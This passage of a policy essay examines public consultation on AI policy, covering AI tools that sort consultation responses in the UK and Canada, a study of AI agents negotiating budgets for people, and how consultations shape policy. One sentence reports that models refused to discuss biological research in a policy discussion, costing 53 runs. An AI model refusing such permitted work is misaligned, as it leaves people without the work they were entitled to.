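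Group figures can also show whose objection is blocking a proposal. Organisers can report results for the groups that the software finds and by characteristics that participants declare, such as working for an AI company, as long as the groups are large enough to protect privacy. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) proposes measuring how poorly a set of chosen opinions represents each political group. This would reveal when a list of "consensus" statements contains almost nothing that one group supports.

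Dividing a fixed budget makes participants trade one priority against another. They might split £100 million between outside safety tests, faster approval of AI medical tools, grants for start-ups and help for workers who lose their jobs. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, switched to this kind of task after AI agents representing simulated people agreed on open-ended policy texts at the first opportunity. Dividing a budget among four priorities produced more varied results and more risk of dissatisfaction, as one would expect when priorities compete. However, budgets suit decisions about spending better than decisions about bans, and organisers still choose the options, so a participant who thinks nobody should build the most capable models can't express that view through the budget above.

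That participant's view belongs in a published dissent. The people who hold it could write a page, and the organisers could print it beside the main recommendations with the number who signed. This might make the decision easier to accept. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) found in an experiment with 181 people that exploring other participants' experiences and predicted support for policies increased trust and perceived legitimacy, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their own preferences. The experiment did not test written dissents, so it supports the idea only indirectly. A dissent would also give the government specific objections to answer, such as a claim that six months is too short to find a dangerous ability.

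## Using AI to read public input and to speak for participants

Polis can work from votes alone, but most consultations collect written answers that someone has to read. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or hired consultants read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then go through every answer and note which themes it raises. Language models can do most of this in hours, and governments have begun to use them in consultations on AI itself. Researchers are also testing a more radical idea, in which an AI agent interviews someone and then argues on that person's behalf.

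### How the software sorts comments

The UK's Consult tool is the easiest to examine because the government engineers who built it have published its code. It gives a language model a series of separate tasks. The table lists the steps described in *Consult* (2025), the official record of the tool from the UK's technology department (DSIT), and adds an example of what could go wrong at each.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
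|---|---|---|
| Judging agreement | The model labels each answer as for or against the proposal | It misreads sarcasm or conditional support |
| Finding themes | The model lists the themes in each batch of answers | It overlooks a point that only one person makes |
| Merging themes | The model combines similar themes into a much shorter list | A rare point disappears into a broad theme |
| Neutral wording | The model removes language that takes a side | "Ban AI hiring tools" becomes "regulation of hiring tools" |
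| Sorting | The model assigns each answer to themes and gives a reason | It misses a theme or adds a wrong one |
| Writing | Officials draft a report from the results | "Many respondents" could mean 40 per cent or 4 |

Officials can change the list of themes before the sorting begins and correct the sorting afterwards. Mistakes in the list usually do more damage than sorting errors, because a missing theme affects everyone who raised it rather than a single answer.

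### How well Consult agrees with people

The engineers first tested Consult on a live consultation in Scotland, which drew about 2,000 responses on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six experts from the Scottish Government divided up the answers, checked the themes Consult had assigned and corrected them where necessary. They left the themes unchanged for 60 per cent of the answers, and the median check took 23 seconds.

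Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. For a single answer it is

F1 = 2 × (themes chosen by both) / (themes chosen by Consult + themes chosen by the reviewer).

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The average in Scotland was 0.76. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult came fairly close to the agreement expected between people. However, the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and a busy official may accept a label that merely looks plausible. The reviewers did take longer over longer answers, which suggests they weren't just clicking through.

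Consult was much worse at detecting gaps in its list of themes. It used the label "Other", meant for relevant points that fitted none of the themes, 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way of filing negative comments, but others marked points missing from the list. The reviewers later felt that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, before the software and the officials shortened it.

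The engineers argue that this hardly matters to policy, because the ranking of themes barely changed after the corrections. That is a good defence if officials mainly want to know which themes are most common. But people choose whether to respond to an open call, so the ranking is a poor guide to public opinion anyway, and the most useful comment may come from only one person.

The Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry was a larger test. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, checking them all would have taken about 320 hours, so the experts can have examined only a fraction of them closely. The review team also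 read in detail the submissions from organisations with a stake in the industry.

This time the engineers compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. Its scores of 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other are impressive, since the groups scored only 0.74 against each other. The same announcement includes a more flattering comparison, in which Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This is misleading because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had only one.

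Officials hope Consult will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. The UK government also used it on its Digital Inclusion Action Plan, which drew 800 responses, and seems to have used it on a 2026 consultation about children's lives online, including possible age restrictions on AI chatbots. By July the tool had a waiting list, and the government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for making it available across government.

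Pressure to check the AI's work less will probably grow. The UK government said after the Scottish test that officials would always review the themes and the sorting, but the Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer once they could trust the results. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how to use AI and still make sure that every response is properly read and considered.

These tests also cover only the sorting. Reber (2025) observes in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know far better how to evaluate a translation than a summary of a political debate. A minister therefore can't tell from an F1 score of 0.8 for the sorting whether the final report is fair.

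### Canada's four models

Before its 2025 sprint, Canada had used AI in a 2024 public consultation on how the federal public service should use the technology. Staff used Microsoft Copilot to help combine the online submissions and draft parts of the report. They removed names beforehand and checked the text afterwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

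ISED built a larger system for the roughly 64,600 answers to the sprint. Survey software analysed keywords and sentiment. ISED then used four language models to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes: Claude Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini Flash from Google, Command A from Cohere and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI. The minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters in December 2025 that an in-house AI platform was also translating comments, Global News reported. Staff reviewed the results at several stages. Outside researchers commented on the method and suggested a way to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED's published summary paraphrases or copies some of the AI's text.

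ISED says the system had "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising answers. At exactly 90 per cent, it would have miscategorised about 6,500 answers. Random errors would make little difference to the main themes, but errors concentrated among unusual arguments could remove most of those arguments. ISED did not publish how it defined success or how many answers its staff checked, so readers cannot assess its claim of "unbiased reporting".

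In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, political scientist Attard-Frost points out that ISED also did not disclose its instructions to the models, its criteria for classifying answers or its reasons for using four models, and that respondents couldn't opt out of having AI process what they wrote. Attard-Frost accepts that automation has a role in large consultations but thinks this summary reduced real conflicts to a "false consensus". ICLMG went further in its launch statement for the People's Consultation, complaining that AI was assessing the responses "rather than public officials". This overstates the problem, since officials did review the results, though nobody outside ISED knows how thoroughly.

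When Geist compared the task force's reports with the official summary, he also noticed that some experts thought government grants had shielded AI companies from market discipline, a criticism the summary didn't address. It is unclear whether a model or an official left it out. Scassa points out that people spin results too, but that a technical process can give a misleading impression of objectivity. She also credits ISED for disclosing its use of AI and publishing the data, which let others test its conclusions.

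In BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists searched the answers for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. These figures don't show that Canadians were evenly split, because a search for "ethics" also counts someone who thinks ethical worries are exaggerated, and one entry can mention both benefits and harms. But the article does give readers numbers, which ISED's summary mostly lacks. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office didn't say.

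### How a summary can lose a warning

Suppose a government proposes that AI companies must report serious incidents within three days, and it receives ten comments:

1. "Three days is too short."
2. "We need a week to investigate properly."
3. "Small firms can't afford the paperwork."
4. "Please give start-ups a simpler form."
5. "Who is going to pay for this?"
6. "Publish every report."
7. "Customers should be able to read the reports."
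8. "Good idea. People have a right to know."
9. "Put the reports online."
10. "If our monitoring software crashes, the AI keeps running but records nothing. Your draft covers only recorded incidents."

A model might find four themes: the deadline, costs, publication and gaps in monitoring. To shorten the list, it merges everything except publication into "practical difficulties for companies". The summary then reads, "Respondents wanted incident reports to be public. Many also raised practical difficulties for companies, especially smaller ones."

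Both sentences are true, and a reviewer checking the comments against the two remaining themes would find no sorting errors. But the minister never hears about a serious loophole in the rule, which lets a company avoid reporting an accident if its monitoring has failed. Keeping all four themes would help only if the model sorted the tenth comment correctly. If it filed that comment under "costs" and got the other nine right, its success rate would still be 90 per cent.

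Spot checks are unlikely to catch this in a large consultation. If one of 10,000 comments contains the warning and officials check 500 at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. It is better to ask the model separately to list every comment that describes how the policy could fail or cause serious harm, however few people mention it. An official with technical knowledge then reads the whole list. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, so the list can include doubtful cases. In a consultation as small as Colombia's, with 73 responses, officials should read everything.

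### Standards for an AI summary

Noveck, who also wrote about vTaiwan's decline, published the essay *Democracy's Compression Problem* in Reboot Democracy in August 2026. The essay proposes five standards for governments that use AI to process public input. They are easiest to understand as checks a ministry could make.

- Fidelity to what people said: officials compare each claim in the summary with a sample of the original comments.
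- Preserved disagreement: the summary gives the numbers on each side and lists rare but serious objections separately.
- Traceability: readers can click on a claim and see the comments behind it.
- Contestability: respondents see a draft and can ask for corrections if it misrepresents them.
- A link to decisions: officials state which pending decision each finding could affect.

Canada did part of this when ISED published the answers, but anyone who doubts ISED's sentence about "premature deployment" must search through 64,600 answers to find the ones it is based on. Respondents also did not get to correct a draft. In the UK, DSIT says that Consult needs no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and leaves complaints about a consultation to the department that ran it. This reasoning is too narrow, since a summary can affect a decision by leaving something out.

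Traceability can also conflict with privacy. Attard-Frost found that ISED had removed names from the published data but left in personal anecdotes and job descriptions that could identify some people. Before publishing, a ministry could ask respondents whether it may quote them, and show readers only the relevant sentence.

### Agents that speak for people

Even with a perfect summary, people get only one chance to speak, so they can't answer an objection or suggest a compromise. Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do both for them.

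In the main version, an agent asks a person three questions about an AI safety topic. It then represents that person in a text discussion with four other agents, each representing someone else. Each agent sends one message per round. A separate AI, the "Policy Writer", drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

The researchers first had groups of simulated people write open-ended policies for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. In 1,000 discussions, the groups agreed at the first opportunity. Their policies were often similar, and 916 of them required human approval for some kinds of action. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90 per cent of their own groups' policies, but also in 69 per cent of policies from groups that had not included them. Much of the agreement therefore came from their already wanting similar, fairly general rules.

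The researchers therefore switched to budgets, each with four priorities. For AI and cybersecurity, these were better defences, making companies pay when attackers use their AI, certification, and tools for the public. The researchers measured an agent's success by the similarity between its person's preferred budget and the final one:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

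If someone wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chooses 30/30/25/15, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

The team ran 6,000 of these discussions, still with simulated people, and lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. In the remaining 5,947, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later in a round. Whether an agent argued from logic or personal stories made no significant difference. Of the agents running on the five models, those on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least.

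In a repeat of the experiment using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was about 6.2 points more similar to a person's preferences when they had an agent in the discussion than when they did not. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that holds across the whole range tested, an agent that writes 100 words per message instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of being represented at all. Instructing an agent to be as uncooperative as possible, rather than as cooperative as possible, would gain about 3 points.

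A government that let people write their own agents' instructions would therefore reward those who knew these tricks. Once everyone knew them, the discussions would fill with long-winded, stubborn agents. Giving every agent the same model, word limit and instructions on cooperation would prevent most of this, and the speaking order could rotate. Some people have more to say than others, though, and an equal word limit would give a nurse with years of relevant experience no more room than someone with no opinion.

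### What 746 people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited 746 people online, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order: discussing it directly with four AI agents, sending an agent to discuss it for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, sending an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

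In the main results, agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. A figure of 0 per cent would mean that people liked sending an agent no more than using the single AI, and 100 per cent would mean that they liked it as much as taking part directly. The results depend a lot on how the researchers asked the questions. The table shows each method's lead over the single AI in standardised units.

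| Measure | Agents' lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% (from unrounded figures) |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each method | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each method | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". 80 per cent were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. People changed their budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them (13.9 points on average, compared with 15.4), which is a disadvantage if the government wants people to learn about the issue as well as state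 a view.

In this study's "direct discussion", AI simulated the other four participants. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly, where people meet one another. The human participants split evenly when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried.

All eight researchers work for Google DeepMind, one of them also at the University of Chicago, and the agents in the human study ran on Gemini. Google could profit from selling such agents and from weaker AI regulation. But the team registered its hypotheses in advance, reported the less favorable results and recommended using agents to amplify people's input instead of replacing it. Independent researchers should repeat the study with other companies' models and real people in the discussion.

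Simulating people without interviewing them would be much harder to justify. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes a simulation in which simulated adults, built from answers to an international skills survey, judged 20 policies in Canada's AI strategy. The researchers say they do not treat the results as estimates of public opinion. Such a simulation may help officials anticipate objections, but no Canadian asked to be represented by it.

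### When AI companies' products summarise views on AI companies

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere all had a stake in Canada's AI strategy, and ISED used models from all four to process the public's views on it. Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when DSIT described it in May 2025. The question of whether to use models from companies with a stake in the policy will come up again with the Government of Canada's (2026) consultation on AI transparency, which ran from July to September and covered how to track serious incidents. AI companies would have to follow any rules that result.

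Cohere was in an especially awkward position because its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the task force while its model helped to summarise both the public's answers and the task force's reports. In her submission, quoted in BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, Pineau wrote that "we must aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on AI. This shows what she wanted, but it isn't evidence that Cohere's model played down criticism.

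There seems to be no evidence that any company has rigged a summary. It would be difficult to do, because officials write the instructions and a company may not know that its model is reading a particular consultation. DSIT says that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the responses that Consult processes.

An unintended bias is more likely. Most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested leaned towards industry and away from labour unions. Such a model might describe a company's objection as "regulatory concerns" and a union's as "scepticism". Using four models would not necessarily correct this, because they may share the bias. Using several would help most if each sorted the same answers separately and officials investigated the differences, but ISED didn't say whether it did this.

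Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents representing members of the public could discuss corporate or government information that the public isn't allowed to see. This is appealing for AI safety, since companies hold many of the key facts. But the people represented couldn't check whether their agents had understood the secret evidence or argued well from it. If an AI company supplied both the evidence and the agents, those people would have to trust the company completely.

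Governments can reduce these risks and still use AI analysis. Officials can take comments that criticise AI companies, replace the company names with those of supermarkets or banks, and see whether the model summarises them differently. They can also run an open-weights model on government computers, have people write the final summary, and publish all the instructions they gave the model. At the Water Commission's price of £240 per run, repeating the sorting with three rival models would cost £720. If the models classify a comment differently, an official can read it to see what the person meant.

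## Answering participants and tracing what changed in policy

After reading the public's answers, officials have to decide what to do about them and explain those decisions to participants. Many skip the explanation, as officials in Colombia and the United States did. Participants then can't tell whether an idea was rejected on its merits or never considered, and researchers have to work out for themselves whether the consultation changed anything.

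### What a good reply contains

In a good government response, officials list each recommendation and state whether they accept it, accept part of it or reject it. They give the reason, name who will act and set a date. If a call for comment draws thousands of answers, they can group similar proposals, as long as unusual ones keep their own entries.

Suppose a citizens' assembly recommends that hospitals tell patients whenever AI has helped to diagnose them. A useful entry in the government's response might read: "Accepted in part. Hospitals will tell patients when AI has influenced a diagnosis, but not when it has only sorted scans by urgency, because a doctor examines every scan. The health minister will issue the rule by 1 June." Anyone could then check on 2 June whether the minister had issued the rule. A ministry that only summarises might write, "Participants stressed the importance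 of transparency in healthcare," which contains no commitment that the public could check.

France answered participants in detail after its citizens' convention on climate, which President Emmanuel Macron announced in 2019. A table from the Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2021) compares each of the citizens' proposals with the government's climate bill and gives it a status, such as "partly implemented", with reasons. The citizens had wanted to ban advertising that people have not chosen to see. According to the table, the bill largely departed from this aim to protect freedom of expression, freedom of enterprise and property rights, but it gave consumers, local councils and the media more control over people's exposure to advertising. Citizens who disagree with the decision can therefore challenge the specific reasons for it. By contrast, ISED's summary of Canada's AI sprint reports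 only themes, so readers have to search the later strategy for anything the public suggested.

### How to trace a proposal

Even a detailed reply is the government's own account, so outsiders need a way to check it. They can do this in six steps:

1. List the proposals.
2. Compare the last draft policy from before the consultation with the final version, clause by clause.
3. Search budgets, speeches and older drafts for signs of what the government already meant to do.
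4. Look for other pressures in the same direction, such as a court ruling or a campaign.
5. Ask officials, participants and opposition politicians what happened, and check their memories against dated documents.
6. Wait, then find out whether the government did what it announced.

Just listing the proposals from a consultation can be difficult. In *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes*, Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith (2016) tried to list them for 39 consultations by Spanish local governments. They had a final report for only 11. For most of the others they used interim reports, minutes or spreadsheets, and for one they had to reconstruct the list from interviews.

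An invented example shows why comparing drafts matters. In May, an assembly recommends that the government publish a register of the AI systems its departments use. In December, the government releases its policy and announces that it has adopted the recommendation.

| Part of the proposal | Draft policy, March | Assembly, May | Final policy, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public register | Included | Requested | Included |
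| Supplier and purpose of each system | Included | Requested | Included |
| Error rates | Left out | Requested for every system | Included for systems that help decide who gets benefits |
| Police systems | Left out | Requested | Left out |

On a generous count, the government could claim to have adopted three of the four parts, but the assembly can have influenced only the one about error rates, which the government accepted for some systems and not others. The other two were already in the March draft, and the finance ministry had set aside money for the register in February.

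The assembly's influence on the decision to publish error rates also needs checking, because the national auditor asked for them in June. An official tells a researcher that her team had always wanted to publish them, that the minister had cut them from the draft, and that the assembly's vote helped her team win the argument. Her word is not enough, since people who organise an assembly have a reason to give it credit. If an email from late May supports her account, the assembly did not supply a new idea but did strengthen one side of a dispute inside the ministry. If the only dated documents cite the auditor, the assembly's influence looks doubtful.

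Something similar seems to have happened in the French region of Occitanie, where a citizens' convention chose 52 priority measures in October 2020. Less than seven weeks later, the regional council put 45 of them (87 per cent) into its development plan. However, Bourdeaud and Ollivier report in *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies?* that much of the work on the plan came before the convention and that someone had "almost drafted" the citizens' work for them. An early draft of the plan would show how much the citizens added, and an early copy of Taiwan's fraud bill would do the same for Taiwan's assembly on AI.

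### What happened to 611 Spanish proposals

The Spanish project is unusual because it followed so many proposals for so long. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) sampled 611 proposals from the 39 processes, held between 2007 and 2011, taking no more than 20 from each. In 2014 they read records and conducted 162 interviews to find out what had happened to every proposal. They classed a proposal as rejected if a council had formally accepted it and then done nothing.

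Researchers had reliable information on 555 proposals. Councils had implemented 36 per cent in full, changed or partly implemented about 32 per cent, and dropped about 32 per cent. Councils implemented every proposal in only four processes and none in only three, so most councils chose among the proposals.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic affected a proposal's chances, with the others held constant. One characteristic was participatory budgeting, in which residents choose how to spend money the council has set aside.

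| Characteristic | Chance of full implementation | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 20% |
| Strong support from only one of them, or neither | 17% | 50% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 21% |
| No outside funding | 31% | 36% |
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 40% |
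| Process had facilitators, good information and outside consultants | 45% | 23% |
| Process had none of these | 24% | 44% |
| Participatory budgeting | 51% | 19% |
| Other kinds of process | 30% | 36% |

The size and wealth of the town made no detectable difference, and neither did its previous experience with public participation.

Councils therefore mostly did what was cheap and what they already favoured. Font and colleagues accept that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any public process. The 36 per cent measures how often councils did what residents asked, whether or not the request had changed a council's mind.

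Some of the results may also be less reliable than they appear in the table. The researchers relied mainly on interviewees to judge whether a proposal had challenged existing policy, and after three or more years, people may remember successful proposals as uncontroversial. Badly run processes that left no records are missing, so the true success rate is probably lower. And a council that pays for facilitators may have been more willing to act from the start, in which case hiring one would not help the residents of a reluctant council.

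Many of the proposals were also small, such as paving a stretch of road. A national rule that companies must get approval before releasing a powerful AI model would be expensive to enforce, would break with existing policy in most countries and might have opponents inside the ministry. Going by the Spanish figures, its chances would be much worse than 36 per cent.

### The French climate convention and its rival counts

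The French convention made bigger demands. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, met from October 2019 to June 2020 and proposed 149 measures to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 he rejected three and committed to the other 146.

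At least four sources examine what followed the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Natura Sciences (2021), an environmental news site, reports the government's own figures. Courant (2021), a political scientist who observed the convention, gives a far lower estimate in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*. Bourdeaud and Ollivier looked at the results after two years, and *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) assesses the longer-term effects.

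| Count | Carried out | Changed, partial or under way | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, early 2021 | 75 (50%) | 71 (48%) | 3 (2%) |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier, two years on | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Much of the disagreement is about what "carried out" means. The government's two figures add up to 146, so it counted every measure Macron had not personally vetoed as done or on its way. Courant put only unmodified proposals in his top category. On rail investment, for example, the citizens wanted an extra €1.1 billion a year until 2027, and the government announced €4.75 billion. Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of climate groups, calculated that only €650 million of this was new investment, or about seven months' worth of what the citizens had requested. By December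 2020 the government's tracking website listed 51 measures as partly or fully implemented, but the network judged that about 30 of them fell far short, according to CDURABLE.info's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020).

Courant also made his count before the main climate law passed in August 2021, so some measures he counted as rejected may have returned later in a weaker form. Progress on others was reversed. When members marked the government's work in February 2021, they gave their highest score, 6.1 out of 10, to a planned change to the constitution, but Courant reports that Macron had abandoned the referendum on it by June.

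All four counts also weight every measure equally. Suppose nine of a convention's ten proposals would each cut emissions by one million tonnes, and the tenth would cut them by 11 million. A government that adopted only the nine smaller ones could report 90 per cent success while achieving 45 per cent of the total reduction. In France, the bill left out some of the boldest ideas, including a tax on heavy vehicles and a ban on advertising polluting products.

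The members were very critical of the result, but they evidently blamed the government's reply more than the method. About 120 of them voted at the last session, and on average they gave the government 2.5 out of 10 for how close its decisions would bring France to the emissions target. They gave 7.7 to the idea that such conventions can improve democratic life.

None of the counts, however, measures what the convention itself caused. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. Macron agreed only to close some routes with a rail journey of less than two and a half hours, and Réseau Action Climat (2020) pointed out at the time that he had announced this before the convention began. A tracker could easily record this as a modified proposal even though the citizens had not changed his plan.

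The 2025 study provides better evidence of influence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several recommendations had not been part of established political debate until the convention raised them, so the government is unlikely to have been planning them already. They also found that the government responded more to detailed recommendations and preferred incentives to regulation. That preference matters for AI safety policy because many proposals, such as compulsory testing, are forms of regulation.

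### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

Written consultations can also coincide with a change of policy, and the UK's consultation on copyright and AI is the clearest case so far. AI developers train their models on enormous numbers of copyrighted books, songs and pictures. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the government asked what the law should allow and offered four options:

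- leave the law alone
- require developers to get a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception that lets developers copy works for training
- create the same exception but let rights holders opt out, with transparency rules for developers

The government preferred the last option, which only about 3 per cent of respondents supported. It received 11,520 responses, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many copied or built on templates from campaigners.

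In 2025 the issue became a major dispute in parliament during debates on a data bill. Berry and Huang explain that the compromise that ended the dispute required the government to publish a report on AI and copyright and an economic assessment of its options. The government issued a progress statement that December. In its full report of 18 March 2026, it announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out.

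Lawyers disagree about what the new position rules out. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) treats the broad exception without an opt-out as ruled out too, whereas Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says all the options remain open. The government's wording is closer to Osborne Clarke's reading, because the government promises to gather more evidence and consider other approaches. For now the law is unchanged, and companies still need a licence to copy protected works for commercial AI training in the UK.

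The respondents helped to stop something they disliked, but they didn't get the stronger protection many of them wanted. Most also asked that developers disclose the sources of their training material. The government agreed that more transparency would help rights holders, but offered only to develop best practice with industry and to watch what other countries do. As a reply, the report is much better than a bare summary because it gives the objections, the government's position and its reasons on each subject. Its main weakness is that most of the promised work has no deadline.

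### Whether the consultation or the campaign changed the policy

Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that, while the consultation was open, well-known figures from the creative industries campaigned prominently against letting developers use their work without explicit consent. Many of the responses used templates supplied by campaigners, so the campaign and the consultation are hard to separate.

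The number of responses cannot explain the outcome by itself. Almost 9,000 people wrote to the White House about copyright in 2025, but its AI Action Plan did not address the subject. British campaigners had a bill before parliament that their allies could use to force concessions from the government. The comparison suggests that the campaign explains the British outcome, though the two governments also had different aims, and a president who had already promised to remove barriers to AI was always going to be harder to persuade.

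But unlike a creators' campaign, the consultation also drew objections from the AI and research sectors, where some respondents thought the government's plan would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries. Ministers had presumably seen the opt-out as a compromise, and they now had evidence that it satisfied neither side. The government's report gives "strong views from the consultation" as one reason for dropping the plan, along with gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws.

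Some other possible causes of the policy change look weaker. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many of the most interesting claims in the closely followed lawsuit between Getty Images and Stability AI were dropped at trial, before the judgment in November 2025. A House of Lords committee published its own report on 6 March 2026, only twelve days before the government's report, so it had little time to influence the government's text.

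The advice that officials gave ministers in spring 2025 would be the best evidence of how much the consultation, rather than the campaign, changed the policy. If officials recommended dropping the opt-out as soon as they had read the responses, the consultation deserves much of the credit. If they kept defending it until the fight in parliament, the campaign deserves more. The most likely explanation, on the public evidence, is that the campaign made the plan politically damaging and the consultation gave ministers a respectable reason to back down.

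### What makes influence likelier

These cases suggest some conditions under which the public is more likely to change a policy, but they are not experiments, and they often differ in several ways at once.

Timing is probably the most basic factor in whether a consultation changes policy. The UK government consulted on a change to copyright before writing it into law, so it could back down fairly easily. Belgium's citizens delivered their complaint about deepfakes months after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act. Participatory budgeting is also well timed, because the council has committed the money but not yet chosen the projects.

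It also helps to name a decision-maker with the power to deliver. Macron's promise depended partly on parliament, which could amend or reject whatever he sent it. A minister who controls the rules on AI in hospitals could make a narrower promise and keep it. The Spanish results suggest that organisers should also win civil servants' support, but steering participants towards ideas that officials already like would raise the adoption rate without increasing the public's influence.

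A legal duty to reply can at least make a government explain itself. The UK's copyright report also appears to serve as the government's response to the consultation, as Fairhurst (2026) notes in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*. Parliament had given ministers nine months from 19 June 2025 to publish it, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, and they did so right at the deadline. In France, Giraudet (2022) and other researchers who observed the climate convention want firmer commitments on how governments follow up such proposals. The think tank Terra Nova, in *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, wants the commissioning body's commitment written into law. In September 2026 the Court of Auditors called for a right to follow-up when the government or others refer questions to France's Economic, Social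 and Environmental Council, which hosted the convention, Jacquot (2026) reports in *Grand débat, conventions, enquêtes*. Under such duties a government would have to give reasons and dates, but it could still reject every proposal.

Participants can press for more if they stay involved. Font and colleagues suggest that participatory budgeting does well partly because residents often help oversee the work afterwards, and officials who know they are being watched may be slower to drop awkward projects. But although the French members publicly gave the government very low marks and demonstrators held more than 160 protests in May 2021, Bourdeaud and Ollivier conclude that none of this made the government change course.

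Follow-up with participants may work better before the final text is written. In Paris, members of a citizens' assembly worked with politicians and civil servants to turn 43 recommendations into 20 measures, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies. They discussed whether each idea was feasible, how long it would take and what the city was already doing. Officials could explain a legal obstacle while citizens could still suggest a way round it, and citizens could object if a revision defeated the purpose of their proposal. A written record of what the city was already doing would also let outsiders distinguish the new measures from those Paris had planned anyway.

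## Whether consultation makes AI policy legitimate

When Canada's AI minister described his strategy as the approach "Canadians told us they wanted", he implied that people should accept it more readily because the government had consulted them. The argument behind that claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom a policy binds should have a say in it.
2. Consultation gives them that say.
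3. They speak with enough information and under fair conditions.
4. What they say affects the decision.
5. So the policy has a better claim to their acceptance than the same policy made without them.

The argument concludes only that consultation makes a policy more legitimate than it would otherwise be. A policy can also earn acceptance by working well or by coming from an elected parliament, so a flaw in the argument would mean that the consultation added little, not that the policy is illegitimate. Each premise must hold, however strong the others are, since even a well-briefed assembly adds no legitimacy of this kind if nobody with power reads its report.

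### Who should have a say

The best reason to give the public a say in AI safety policy is that somebody has to choose how much risk to accept, and technical knowledge doesn't settle that choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said recently that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right about the trade-off, but most of the people who would be harmed are outside OpenAI.

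Even experts who worry about AI can overlook the public's role in governing it. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that society appears in their statement only as a beneficiary. Landemore wants ordinary people to help decide what AI is for.

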